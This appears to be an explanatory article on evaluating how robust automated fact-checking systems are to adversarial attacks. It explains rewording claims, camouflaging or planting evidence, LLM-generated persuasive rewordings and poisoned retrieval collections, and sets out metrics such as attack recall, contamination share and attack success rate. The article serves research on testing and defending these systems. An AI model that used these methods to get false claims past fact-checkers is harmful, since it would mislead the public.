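# Measuring the robustness of automated fact-checking: accuracy, retrieval of altered evidence, and shifts to "not enough information"

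## What does an attack on an automated fact-checker try to change?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge claims against written evidence. The software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a claim, then returns a verdict that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. The appeal of automation is speed, since false claims spread online faster than people can check them. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) reported in *Fact-Saboteurs* that professional fact-checkers still worked mainly by hand, though some organisations had begun to build prototypes to assist them.

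Anyone who wants a false claim to pass has a reason to interfere with an automated fact-checker. Robustness is the degree to which the system's verdicts stay correct despite interference. Researchers usually test it by running a system on the same claims with and without the interference and reporting the drop in accuracy, the share of claims that receive the right verdict. An attacker can lower accuracy in quite different ways, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how a system gets from a claim to a verdict.

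### From claim to verdict

Most systems check a claim, such as the false claim "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon", in three steps, which Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) describe in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*. The first step, document retrieval, picks a few relevant documents from a collection that may hold millions. Early systems compared the words of the claim with the words of each document. Later ones extract the names in the claim and look up the matching Wikipedia pages, in this case those on the Eiffel Tower and Lyon.

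Next, a ranking model scores every sentence on those pages for relevance to the claim and keeps the best few, often five, to save computation. In the last step, a second model compares the claim with the selected sentences and gives the verdict. If one of the sentences places the tower on the Champ de Mars in Paris, the verdict should be "refuted" (REF), because a tower can stand in only one city. If the sentences cover only the tower's height, builder and visitor numbers, the verdict should be "not enough information" (NEI), even though the answer is elsewhere on the same page. The part of the system that selects evidence is the retriever, and the part that reaches a verdict from it is the verifier.

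The cap of five matters for attacks because each passage that takes a place keeps another out. *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) reports how well a system called KGAT retrieves evidence when it is not under attack. KGAT pairs the claim with each retrieved sentence, treats each pair as a node in a graph, passes information between the nodes, and combines their predictions into one weighted verdict. On development data, its retriever reached a recall of 94.4 per cent for gold evidence, meaning the passages that human annotators marked as sufficient to decide a claim. Its precision was only 27.3 per cent, so nearly three quarters of the sentences sent to the verifier were ones no annotator had marked. A false sentence can therefore reach the verifier by outranking one of these unmarked sentences, even if it ranks below the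 gold evidence.

### The claims: FEVER and AVeriTeC

Much of the research on attacks uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote short factual claims based on sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular pages. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing one thing with a similar or dissimilar one (such as Paris with Lyon), or making them more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim "supported" (SUP), "refuted" (REF) or "not enough information" (NEI). They recorded the gold evidence for the first two labels.

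The second round of annotators labeled a claim NEI, whether or not it had been altered, if it was too general or too specific to settle from anything in Wikipedia. No claims had to be written specifically for this label. Thorne and colleagues asked the annotators to err on the side of caution. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships, so that claim is labeled NEI.

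Claims labeled "not enough information" (NEI) have no gold evidence, so Thorne and colleagues had to supply substitute evidence to train a verifier on that label. For their most accurate full system, they paired each NEI claim with a sentence from the Wikipedia page that their retriever ranked closest to the claim. A verifier trained this way learns to answer NEI when the text is on the right topic but neither supports nor refutes the claim.

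*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is closer to what fact-checkers do. It contains 4,568 real claims from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each check into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool meant to show only pages older than the claim. Another annotator then reached a verdict from those questions and answers alone. If this differed from the earlier annotator's verdict, new annotators repeated the work, and if the verdicts still differed, the claim was dropped.

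AVeriTeC has four labels. Three correspond to FEVER's, with "not enough evidence" in place of NEI. The fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. "Not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" are both neutral verdicts, which neither support nor refute the claim. Together they make up only about 15 per cent of the 500 development claims, while 61 per cent are refuted, because journalists tend to check claims they doubt. In FEVER's development set the three labels are equally common. AVeriTeC also comes with a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, as *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes, so that researchers can test a system without the live web. Researchers studying attacks can also tamper with this fixed collection.

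InFact and DEFAME, two systems that researchers have attacked on AVeriTeC, rely on large language models. InFact splits a claim into sub-questions, retrieves evidence for each, and combines the answers into a verdict. It won a 2024 fact-checking competition, according to TU Darmstadt's *Multimodal AI Lab Wins Fact-Checking Challenge* (2024). DEFAME, its successor, handles images as well as text and plans its own searches. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues designed it to search again whenever its verdict is "not enough information" (NEI), for up to three rounds (*DEFAME*, 2024).

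### Changing the claim or changing the evidence

An attacker can target either the claim or the evidence. To attack the claim, the attacker leaves the documents unchanged and rewords the claim, or writes a new one, so that the system misjudges it. For example, somebody might post that "the big iron tower everyone photographs is down in Lyon". Leaving out the Eiffel Tower's name keeps the meaning but can make the right documents harder to retrieve. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, cite an experiment in which casual rephrasing of FEVER claims lowered one document retriever's recall from 90 to 72.2 per cent.

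An attack on the evidence changes the documents and leaves the claim fixed. Liu and colleagues counted 13 attacks of this type in their survey, against 38 on claims, and put a few more in a third group that generates claims and evidence together. Attacks on evidence have precedents outside the laboratory. Abdelnabi and Fritz list Wikipedia edits that deleted political scandals, and one that changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". The open web offers more opportunities to alter evidence. He, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fact2Fiction* that AVeriTeC's evidence comes from 397,491 sources, including platforms where users post their own material.

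Abdelnabi and Fritz classify the two kinds of Wikipedia edit by their purpose. Camouflaging means altering relevant evidence so that the system no longer finds it or can no longer use it. For the Lyon claim, an attacker could remove the location from the sentence that places the tower in Paris, or change the sentence in a way that a reader might not notice but that makes the retriever rank it low. Abdelnabi and Fritz compare this to a "smarter delete" because the passage is still there and no missing text raises suspicion. Planting means introducing evidence for the wrong verdict, such as a sentence that puts the tower in Lyon.

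The attacker's goal limits which claims they can target. Camouflaging needs relevant evidence to hide, so it applies only to claims labelled SUP or REF, not NEI. Planting works most naturally on REF and NEI claims, where the attacker supplies support that the real documents lack. Making the fact-checker refute a true claim is harder, because the attacker must first find a counterclaim that is incompatible with it. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote such counterclaims by hand for 150 supported claims and had limited success.

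Attacks also differ in how much control the attacker has over the collection. With "replace" access, the attacker can substitute an altered passage for the original. With "add" access, the attacker can only add new passages alongside the old ones, like someone who cannot edit a newspaper's archive but can publish their own pages. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran several attacks on KGAT under both conditions. The table gives KGAT's accuracy in per cent on supported and on refuted claims.

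| Attack, by its effect on the evidence | Replace: SUP / REF | Add: SUP / REF |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0 / 71.2 | 89.0 / 71.2 |
| Camouflaging: text looks unchanged to a reader | 39.7 / 50.3 | 88.3 / 70.6 |
| Camouflaging: some words differ | 50.7 / 59.8 | 88.8 / 70.3 |
| Camouflaging: paraphrase omits the relevant fact | 51.0 / 54.3 | 88.8 / 71.0 |
| Planting: rewritten passage agrees with the false claim | not tested / 49.2 | not tested / 51.2 |

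While the original stayed in place, all three versions of camouflaging left accuracy within one percentage point of the baseline, as one would expect, because the retriever could still return the undisguised sentence. Planting was nearly as damaging under "add" as under "replace", even though the refuting evidence was still available. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the verifier responds to any agreement with the claim and gives too little weight to evidence against it, perhaps because its training never included conflicting evidence. They also caution that the failure of camouflaging under "add" applies to the attacks and systems tested. A future attack might add passages that push the original out of the top five.

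### What each goal predicts

Researchers can quantify these goals with two measures. Attack recall is the share of all altered or planted passages that the retriever returns. The shift to "not enough information" (→NEI) takes the predictions that the attack changed and gives the share that became NEI.

Suppose an attacker has camouflaged the sentence about Paris. If the attack works as intended, the retriever ranks that sentence below the top five, and attack recall is low. Sentences about the tower's height and builder take its place. They are on topic but don't give a location, and verifiers learn to answer NEI when the evidence is like this. None of these sentences puts the tower in Lyon, so the verdict is unlikely to change from REF to SUP. Most of the changed verdicts should therefore be NEI.

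The prediction about verdicts is firmer than the one about recall. Camouflaging can also succeed when the retriever returns the altered passage, provided the passage no longer contains the fact that decided the claim. Attack recall may then be quite high while the verdicts still move to NEI. An attack that crowded out the original with irrelevant passages would contradict the recall prediction, because those passages would have to rank high to displace the original.

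A planting attack can succeed only if the retriever returns the planted passages, because a sentence that puts the tower in Lyon can't affect the verdict unless the verifier receives it. Retrieval should be easy, since a sentence written to agree with a claim will share its names and much of its wording. Once the sentence is among the five the verifier receives, it supports a SUP verdict. Attack recall should therefore be high and →NEI low. Abdelnabi and Fritz expect the same and report both measures for their attacks on KGAT.

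AVeriTeC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence," complicates the prediction for verdicts. If the planted sentence and the true one both reach the verifier, that label reasonably describes the evidence. A planting attack can therefore produce neutral verdicts without hiding anything, and a researcher who groups all neutral verdicts together could mistake it for camouflaging.

The two goals predict opposite results, so whether a high value on either measure indicates a successful attack depends on the goal. For example, an attack recall of 20 per cent and a →NEI of 85 per cent would indicate success if the attacker meant to hide evidence. If the attacker meant to plant evidence, the same figures would mean that four fifths of the planted passages never reached the verifier, and that most of the changed verdicts did not become the one the attacker wanted. Evaluators therefore have to state the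 attacker's goal, the targeted claims and the attacker's access before they report the numbers. He et al. do this for their attack on DEFAME and InFact, in which the attacker can only add passages and wants a supported claim refuted or a refuted claim supported. If a false claim moves from "refuted" to "not enough evidence", this attack has removed the correct verdict but has not achieved its goal.

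## What does a fall in accuracy show?

A fall in accuracy shows that a system gives the right verdict on fewer claims after an attack than before it. The measured size of the fall depends partly on the attack and partly on the researcher's choices about what counts as right, which claims to include and how many attempts the attacker gets at each claim. Liu and colleagues found no common framework for these choices in the attacks they surveyed, so readers can't compare two published falls without knowing how each was computed.

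### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the FEVER score

Accuracy, the simplest measure, depends only on the verdict. The figures from before and after an attack should cover the same claims. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, wrote 65 rules that reword or negate FEVER claims, but the rules fitted only 2,708 of the 9,999 claims in their development set. They therefore took the "before" figure from those 2,708 claims. One system reached 71.2 per cent on them and 69.7 per cent on the whole set, so using the whole set as the baseline would have understated its fall by 1.5 percentage points.

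Accuracy per label is accuracy computed only on claims with the same correct verdict. When Abdelnabi and Fritz replaced the evidence with text that looks unchanged to a reader, KGAT's accuracy fell by 49.3 points on supported claims and 20.9 points on refuted ones.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of claims given the label that should have it, and recall is the share of claims that should have the label that are given it. On AVeriTeC's development claims, 61 per cent of which are refuted, a system that always answered "refuted" would have an accuracy of 61 per cent. Its F1 would be 0.76 for "refuted" and zero for the other three labels, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.19.

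Neither measure depends on the evidence that the system retrieved, so a lucky guess counts in full. The FEVER score adds a condition:

FEVER score = claims with the right verdict and a complete gold evidence set ÷ all claims

A claim can have several sets of gold evidence, and the system must retrieve every sentence of at least one set. Thorne and Vlachos give the example "Lily James has been on TV". One set is a single sentence about her first role in a British television series. Another pairs a sentence about her part in *Downton Abbey* with a sentence from a different page that identifies *Downton Abbey* as a television drama. A system that answers SUP after retrieving only one sentence of that pair gets no credit. NEI claims have no gold evidence, so the system needs only the right verdict.

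Requiring the right evidence as well as the right verdict can greatly lower a system's score. FEVER 2.0 was a 2019 competition in which some teams built fact-checkers and others wrote claims to break them. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight systems gave the right verdict on an average of 43.1 per cent of the claims from one paraphrasing attack. All eight had a FEVER score of zero on those claims because none combined the right verdict with the right evidence. The analysis covered only nine claims from that attack, but the systems also scored zero on another attack, with 38 claims, where their accuracy was 16.1 per cent.

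### Potency and resilience

FEVER 2.0 had to rank attacks as well as systems. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues had proposed a measure for each in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. Both measures use F(s, a), the FEVER score of system s on the claims of attack a, and a weight, c(a), the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task.

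Potency(a) = c(a) × average over all systems s of [1 − F(s, a)]

Resilience(s) = Σ c(a) × F(s, a) ÷ Σ c(a), with both sums over all attacks a

Potency is the systems' average error rate, reduced to account for faulty claims. Resilience is a system's average score, with less weight on attacks that contain many faulty claims. If a system scores 40 per cent on an attack with 90 per cent correct claims and 70 per cent on one with 50 per cent correct claims, its resilience is (0.9 × 40 + 0.5 × 70) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 50.7 per cent, whereas its plain average is 55 per cent.

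Neither measure shows how far an attack lowers accuracy. Potency measures the shortfall from a perfect score, so it includes errors that systems make without an attack. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks*, a sample of unmodified FEVER claims, scored as though it were an attack, had a potency of 43.5 per cent. The strongest real attack, a set of hand-written rules, reached 56.5 per cent, only 13 percentage points higher.

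Resilience measures how well a system performs under attack, and it can rank systems differently from the size of the fall in their scores. In FEVER 2.0, a system called Papelo had the highest resilience, 37.3 per cent, which was 20.1 points below its FEVER score on the ordinary test set. The organisers' baseline system fell by only 16.4 points, the least of all eight, but it also had the lowest resilience, 11.1 per cent. Its starting score of 27.5 per cent left it less room to fall. The baseline lost 60 per cent of its starting score, compared with 35 per cent for Papelo. These comparisons are rough because the ordinary test set and the attacks used different claims.

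### Which claims go into the count

Some researchers leave out the claims that a system already got wrong before the attack. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, do this when they calculate the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = claims right before the attack and wrong after it ÷ claims right before the attack

Suppose a system judges 800 of 1,000 claims correctly. An attack turns 240 of those 800 verdicts wrong and accidentally turns 40 of the 200 wrong verdicts right. Accuracy falls by 20 points, from 80 to 60 per cent, while the attack success rate (ASR) is 240 ÷ 800, or 30 per cent. The fall in accuracy is smaller than the ASR because it subtracts the accidental corrections and divides by all the claims, including the 200 the system already got wrong. The fall in accuracy is more useful to someone deciding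 whether to deploy the system, since users will see all of its verdicts, and the ASR is more useful to someone studying the attack.

A pooled fall in accuracy also depends on the mix of labels, because it is an average of the falls on each label, weighted by how common the labels are. KGAT's losses of 49.3 points on supported claims and 20.9 on refuted ones average 35.1 points if the two labels are equally common. With AVeriTeC's proportions, about 61 refuted claims to every 24 supported ones, the same losses would average 28.9 points. The attack would therefore look weaker on AVeriTeC even if it did the same damage to each kind of claim.

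Pooling can also hide a change in a system's behaviour. When Thorne and Vlachos reworded claims without changing their meaning, Papelo's FEVER score fell by 14.8 points, the smallest fall among the four strongest systems they tested. The fall was small because Papelo had mostly switched to answering NEI, which earned full credit without any evidence when NEI was correct, and not because it understood the reworded claims especially well. On the test of more complex negations, which contained only SUP and REF claims, Papelo's score fell by 37.6 points, the largest fall of the four. Those negations may also have been harder, so the NEI claims need not explain the whole difference. Accuracy per label would have shown how much of it they explained.

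### One rewording or the worst of fifteen

The number of attempts per claim can matter more than either of these choices. For example, Leite and colleagues scored the same set of reworded claims in two ways. They were testing whether the rhetoric common in disinformation also misleads automated fact-checkers. They instructed a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reword each claim once with each of 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording, without changing the facts. An annotator then compared 30 rewordings per technique with the gold evidence. The researchers dropped the eight techniques for which 80 per cent or fewer of these rewordings kept the original label, which left 15 versions of each claim.

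The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a related dataset whose claims are longer and whose evidence includes tables and lists. Leite and colleagues left out NEI claims, so the only possible answers were "true" and "false". Their FEVER test set had 3,333 true claims and 3,333 false ones. They trained three verifiers: RoBERTa, a fairly small model often used for classifying text, and two larger language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In the claim-only condition, the verifier received no evidence and classified each claim from its wording. In the gold-evidence condition, it also received the annotated passages, as if a perfect retriever had found them.

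The two scoring methods correspond to two imagined attackers. The "blind" attacker picks a technique at random, so accuracy is averaged over all 15 versions. The "oracle" attacker can query the verifier and, for each claim, uses the version that pushes the verifier furthest towards the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on FEVER in per cent.

| Verifier | Condition | No attack | Blind | Oracle |
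|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Claim only | 81.4 | 68.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Claim only | 82.8 | 62.3 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Claim only | 84.4 | 68.4 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa | Gold evidence | 94.3 | 76.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gold evidence | 90.3 | 76.1 | 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Gold evidence | 91.4 | 76.0 | 15.0 |

With gold evidence, the blind attacker lowered accuracy by up to 17.9 points (for RoBERTa). This estimates the damage when someone rewords a claim persuasively without knowing how the system will react. It is also the right figure to compare with other attacks that get one attempt. Leite and colleagues tested six of these, including typos, synonyms and neutral paraphrases, and none lowered a verifier's accuracy by more than 10 points on FEVER.

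The oracle attacker left claim-only accuracy at 4.3 per cent or less. A claim counts as correct here only if the verifier judged all 15 versions correctly, so more than 95 per cent of claims had at least one version that produced a wrong verdict. Individual persuasive rewordings succeeded much less often, and RoBERTa still judged 68.2 per cent of them correctly without any evidence.

Much of the collapse in accuracy comes from the number of attempts. If RoBERTa had a 68.2 per cent chance of judging each version correctly, and its errors on the 15 versions were independent, it would judge all of them correctly for about 0.3 per cent of claims (0.682 to the power of 15). With gold evidence, the same calculation gives 1.8 per cent. The actual results, 4.3 and 16.4 per cent, are higher because the errors cluster on certain claims. Any attack that fails two times in three will greatly reduce accuracy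 if the attacker gets 15 tries and only the best one counts. To show that persuasion is especially dangerous in the worst case, the researchers would have had to allow 15 tries for typos and for synonyms as well.

The worst case still matters in practice, because somebody who can submit a claim to a public fact-checker in 15 wordings needs only one to pass. But faulty rewordings also matter more when a test searches for the worst version. Among the techniques that Leite and colleagues kept, about 90 per cent of the checked rewordings had the same label as the original. Most of the others had become too vague to verify, and an attacker looking for wrong verdicts may well select those.

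The average also combines very different results for true and false claims. For RoBERTa with gold evidence, the blind attacker's ASR was 7.0 per cent on false claims and 39.2 per cent on true ones. So the attack mostly made the verifier reject true claims. An attacker who wants falsehoods to pass would have gained much less than the 17.9-point fall suggests.

### When a gold sentence changes but its identifier does not

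Attacks on the evidence cause a further problem for the FEVER score. FEVER identifies a gold sentence by its page and its position on that page, and the scoring formula checks whether the system returned a sentence with that identifier. When an attacker has "replace" access, as in the experiments in which Du and colleagues altered existing documents, a rewritten sentence keeps its identifier and still counts as gold evidence.

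Suppose the gold evidence against the claim "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon" is sentence 1 of the tower's page, and an attacker removes the location from it. A system that still returned sentence 1 and answered REF would earn full credit, although the sentence no longer refutes the claim. Leite and colleagues' results suggest this could happen often. Without any evidence, RoBERTa judged 81.4 per cent of FEVER claims correctly, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, so a verifier can learn to rely heavily on the wording of a claim.

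The FEVER score can also be too low. Another system might pass over the damaged sentence, find the tower's address on a page about Paris and answer REF for a good reason. If no annotator had marked the sentence with the address as evidence, and the system returned no other complete gold set, it would get no credit. After an in-place attack, then, a system that guessed can get a higher FEVER score than one that found sound evidence.

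An evaluator can avoid this by checking the text as well as the identifier, and by removing a sentence from the gold set once it no longer settles the claim, though someone then has to judge each altered sentence. A simpler precaution is to report plain accuracy next to the FEVER score. The problem is smaller with "add" access, because the original sentence keeps its identifier and content, and a planted sentence has a new identifier that is not in any gold set.

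More recent competitions still make accuracy depend on evidence, but in a different way. The 2026 FEVER competition, AVerImaTeC, used real claims that combine images and text. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, call its main measure conditional verdict accuracy, meaning that a verdict counts only if the evidence score passes a threshold. The threshold is a recall of at least 0.3 against the annotated evidence, according to the FEVER Workshop's *AVerImaTeC Shared Task* page. The organisers describe this as similar to the scoring of previous FEVER competitions, which in 2025 used AVeriTeC.

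Participants could use web search as well as the organisers' collection, so the scoring cannot depend on where a sentence appears in one fixed set of pages. If the scoring compares what the evidence states, a passage that has lost the decisive fact should no longer match. This would remove the FEVER score's worst fault under adversarial attack.

A drawback of the threshold is that if an attack lowers the recall for a claim from 0.31 to 0.29, the claim changes from correct to incorrect even though the verdict is the same. Systems may well operate near the threshold. *REVEAL* (2026), which describes one of the entries, reports an evidence recall of 27.7 per cent and a verdict accuracy of 23.6 per cent on the test set. With average recall so close to the threshold, a modest loss of evidence could make many of such a system's claims count as incorrect without changing any verdicts.

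### Different failures with the same fall

A full system can fail because the retriever misses the evidence or because the verifier misjudges it, so a fall in its accuracy does not show which of the two needs repair. Leite and colleagues separated these causes by testing retrievers on their own. Averaged over FEVER and FEVEROUS, rewordings that repeat part of a claim made the verifier, RoBERTa, accept 17.3 per cent of the false claims it had previously rejected, even when it had the gold evidence. The same rewordings lowered the share of gold evidence among the top five results of BM25, a retriever that matches words, by only 6 points. Vague wording harmed both stages more, making the verifier accept 27 per cent of such false claims and lowering BM25's share by 54 points.

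Running the verifier on gold evidence shows how much accuracy it loses by itself under attack, but subtracting that loss from the whole system's loss does not give the retriever's share. In Thorne and Vlachos's tests, one verifier lost 19.9 points with gold evidence but only 11.3 with evidence from a weak retriever. The second loss was smaller because the weak retriever had already reduced accuracy to 50.5 per cent before the attack, leaving fewer correct verdicts to lose. Subtraction would wrongly imply that the retriever had protected the system.

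Accuracy is also the same whichever wrong verdict a system gives. Suppose a fact-checker correctly refutes 80 of 100 false claims, but only 50 after an attack. It may now label the 30 it no longer refutes as NEI, which tells readers that it could not settle them, or as SUP, which tells readers that they are true. Accuracy, accuracy on refuted claims and the FEVER score are identical in the two cases, provided the retrieved evidence is the same. Macro-F1 can differ slightly, because the 30 errors lower the precision of whichever label receives them, but the difference disappears if the system handles SUP and NEI claims equally well and the set contains equal numbers of each. The persuasion study avoids this ambiguity only because its verifiers had just two possible verdicts, so any false claim they got wrong was labelled true.

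## Was the altered evidence retrieved?

Researchers who attack the evidence know which passages they altered or planted, so they can count how many reached the verifier. Ordinary retrieval scores do not include this count. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), most research on fact-checking assumes a clean collection and measures only how well systems retrieve evidence and classify claims.

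For a single claim, let P be the set of altered or planted passages, R the set of passages that the retriever returns, and |P ∩ R| the number of passages in both. Two measures use this number:

Attack recall = |P ∩ R| ÷ |P|

Contamination share = |P ∩ R| ÷ |R|

Attack recall is the fraction of the attacker's passages that the verifier retrieves, and contamination share is the fraction of the verifier's retrieved passages that came from the attacker. Abdelnabi and Fritz report attack recall. He et al. report contamination share, which they call "successful injection rate" (SIR). *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a study of false passages planted in question-answering systems, reports both, calling them recall and precision respectively.

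### Two planted passages or sixty-six

Suppose a fact-checker reads five passages per claim. An attacker plants two passages that wrongly place the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, and the retriever returns both. Attack recall is 2 ÷ 2, or 100 per cent, and the contamination share is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent.

If the attacker plants 66 passages and five of them take all five places, attack recall is 5 ÷ 66, or 7.6 per cent, and the contamination share is 100 per cent. Planting 66 passages is realistic because, in their main comparison, He and colleagues planted up to 8 per cent as many passages as there were clean ones, and each claim had 823 clean passages on average.

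The larger attack would look like a failure if judged by attack recall alone, even though the verifier received only planted text. The low recall does show that 61 of the 66 planted passages were not retrieved, which is useful for estimating the resources an attack needs.

Both measures have ceilings that do not depend on how well the attacker writes. If the system reads k passages and the attacker plants m, attack recall cannot exceed k ÷ m and the contamination share cannot exceed m ÷ k (or 100 per cent, if the fraction exceeds one). Contamination is limited when the attacker plants few passages, and recall when the system reads few. The table gives the ceilings in per cent for a system that reads five passages, including the ceiling for F1, which combines the two measures as 2 × |P ∩ R| ÷ (|P| + |R|).

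| Passages planted | Highest attack recall | Highest contamination share | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 33 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 57 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 66 | 7.6 | 100 | 14 |

Precision and recall are equal when the attacker plants as many passages as the system reads. *PoisonedRAG* used five of each in its main tests, so it could report F1 alone. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attacker planted one text per question and the system again read five, so the highest possible F1 was 0.33. That score would mean the system retrieved every planted text, whereas in *PoisonedRAG* it would mean the system retrieved only about a third of them. Reporting the number of passages planted (|P|), read (|R|) and both planted and read (|P ∩ R|) avoids this problem, since readers can calculate any of the ratios from these counts.

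The method of averaging also matters when the budget varies between claims. If the two cases above were two claims in one test, the mean of their attack recalls would be 53.8 per cent, but pooling the passages first would give 7 ÷ 68, or 10.3 per cent. The contamination share would be 70 per cent either way, because the system reads five passages for each claim. The contamination share can also be ambiguous if a system runs several searches per claim, because the cap then applies to each search and the evaluator has to decide whether to count a passage twice when two searches return it.

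In some studies, the contamination share is part of the setup rather than a result. *GPE* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims from partly poisoned evidence, fixes the proportion of poisoned material in the evidence it supplies. This is a good way to find out how much contamination a verifier can tolerate, but it does not show whether an attacker could get a retriever to return that much.

### Gold evidence and rank

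A contamination share of 40 per cent leaves three places for other passages, and it matters a great deal whether the sentence about Paris is in one of them. If it is, the verifier had the evidence to refute the Lyon claim and misjudged it. If it is not, the verifier never had a fair chance. A companion measure separates these cases:

Gold-evidence recall = |G ∩ R| ÷ |G|

Here G is the gold evidence that the attacker left untouched, and the evaluator compares the value before and after the attack. Planted passages may not lower this value. Most of the sentences that KGAT retrieves without an attack are not gold evidence, so two planted sentences may displace only those. For FEVER claims with several sets of gold evidence, a better measure is how often the retriever returns at least one complete set.

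Gold-evidence recall also covers attacks for which attack recall is uninformative. Someone who rewords the claim alters no passages, so P is empty and attack recall is undefined. The fall in recall that Liu and colleagues cite for casually reworded claims is a similar measure at the document level. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that add "jamming" documents to make correct evidence harder to reach or use. If jamming documents work by crowding out that evidence, attack recall will be high, but only a fall in gold-evidence recall will show that correct evidence was displaced. Gold-evidence recall cannot be measured for a claim if the attacker rewrites its only gold sentence, because no untouched gold evidence remains to count.

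A passage's rank, meaning its position in the retriever's ordering, gives more detail than whether it made the top five. A camouflaged sentence that drops from first place to sixth and one that drops to sixtieth both count as missed, but a system that reads ten passages would still find the one in sixth place. Rank also shows how close a failed planted passage came to reaching the verifier. The median rank before and after the attack is a sensible summary, because a few passages that fall to the bottom of a large collection would dominate the mean.

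### Low recall compared with what?

Low attack recall means that a planting attack failed, but it is what a camouflaging attack aims for. Even so, it doesn't show that a camouflaging attack hid any passages unless the retriever returned those passages before the attack.

Suppose an attacker rewrites all 40 sentences on the Eiffel Tower's page and the retriever returns four of them, giving an attack recall of 10 per cent. If the retriever also returned four of the original 40 sentences, the attack did not cause the low recall. The evaluator therefore needs a pre-attack baseline, the share of the same passages that the retriever returned in their original wording. The attack's effect on retrieval is the drop from that baseline.

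In their main camouflaging tests, Abdelnabi and Fritz edited only sentences that KGAT's own retriever had ranked in the top five. The attack recall they measured, between 16.5 and 60.5 per cent, was therefore a fall from a baseline of 100 per cent, which they did not report separately. The baseline is less certain in another of their tests, where the attacker chose the sentences with an older retriever called ESIM, because some of those sentences may never have been among KGAT's top five.

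Attack recall can also have a minimum above zero. If the relevant pages contain only eight sentences and the attacker edits five, a retriever that returns five sentences must include at least two edited ones. Attack recall then cannot fall below 40 per cent, however well the edits work.

A newly planted passage has no earlier version to compare it with, so it needs another baseline, such as how often the retriever returns ordinary new text on the same topic. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that the retriever returned planted rewrites of existing sentences more often than sentences generated from scratch. They suggest that this is because the original sentences were already relevant.

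### The 2022 experiments with generated articles

Abdelnabi and Fritz knew of only one earlier study of automated attacks on evidence, by Du and colleagues. It still helps show how retrieval relates to damage, although its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems, which use much larger language models. Du and colleagues generated ten false articles per claim with Grover, a language model trained on news, and split them into paragraphs. They added about a million of these documents to the 5.4 million in FEVER's collection and left the originals in place.

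The tests covered three leading systems of the time, KGAT, CorefBERT and MLA, and used refuted and "not enough information" (NEI) claims. KGAT and CorefBERT rank sentences in the same way. MLA's developers trained its retriever on harder examples to teach it to reject irrelevant sentences that look relevant and come from the right documents.

Attack recall was bound to be low because there were ten articles and only five sentences could be retrieved. Even if each article had only ten sentences, those five would be 5 per cent of the total. The contamination share, which is the percentage of retrieved sentences that came from planted documents, is more informative. It was 62.5 per cent for KGAT's retriever and 50.1 per cent for MLA's. The table gives accuracy in per cent on refuted and NEI claims.

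| Evidence | KGAT: REF / NEI | CorefBERT: REF / NEI | MLA: REF / NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 72.5 / 69.0 | 74.0 / 72.1 | 78.7 / 73.1 |
| At most one planted sentence retrieved | 48.6 / 19.5 | 47.2 / 22.4 | 73.0 / 48.8 |
| No limit on planted sentences | 42.5 / 15.6 | 39.6 / 17.5 | 71.8 / 31.9 |
| Planted documents only | 31.5 / 15.4 | 27.1 / 15.3 | 29.8 / 28.3 |

Without a limit on planted sentences, KGAT lost 30 percentage points on refuted claims and 53 on NEI claims, while MLA lost 7 and 41, respectively. But the contamination share was about the same for both labels, so it could not have been used to predict the larger drop on NEI claims.

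Du and colleagues attribute the difference to competition from genuine evidence. A refuted claim usually has such evidence against it, which may reach the verifier alongside the planted text, but an NEI claim has none, so nothing contradicts the planted sentences. Du and colleagues connect this to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material to compete with an attacker's text.

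The last row of the table allows a partial check of this explanation. When only planted documents were available, refuted claims had no genuine evidence either, so there was nothing to compete with the planted documents. MLA's accuracy was then almost the same for both labels, as expected. KGAT was still 16 points more accurate on refuted claims, down from 27 points when the original collection was also available. Competition therefore seems to account for only part of KGAT's gap. Du and colleagues suggest that Grover's text may have been less misleading for refuted claims, or that the language models inside the verifiers had learned enough facts in training to reject some false claims.

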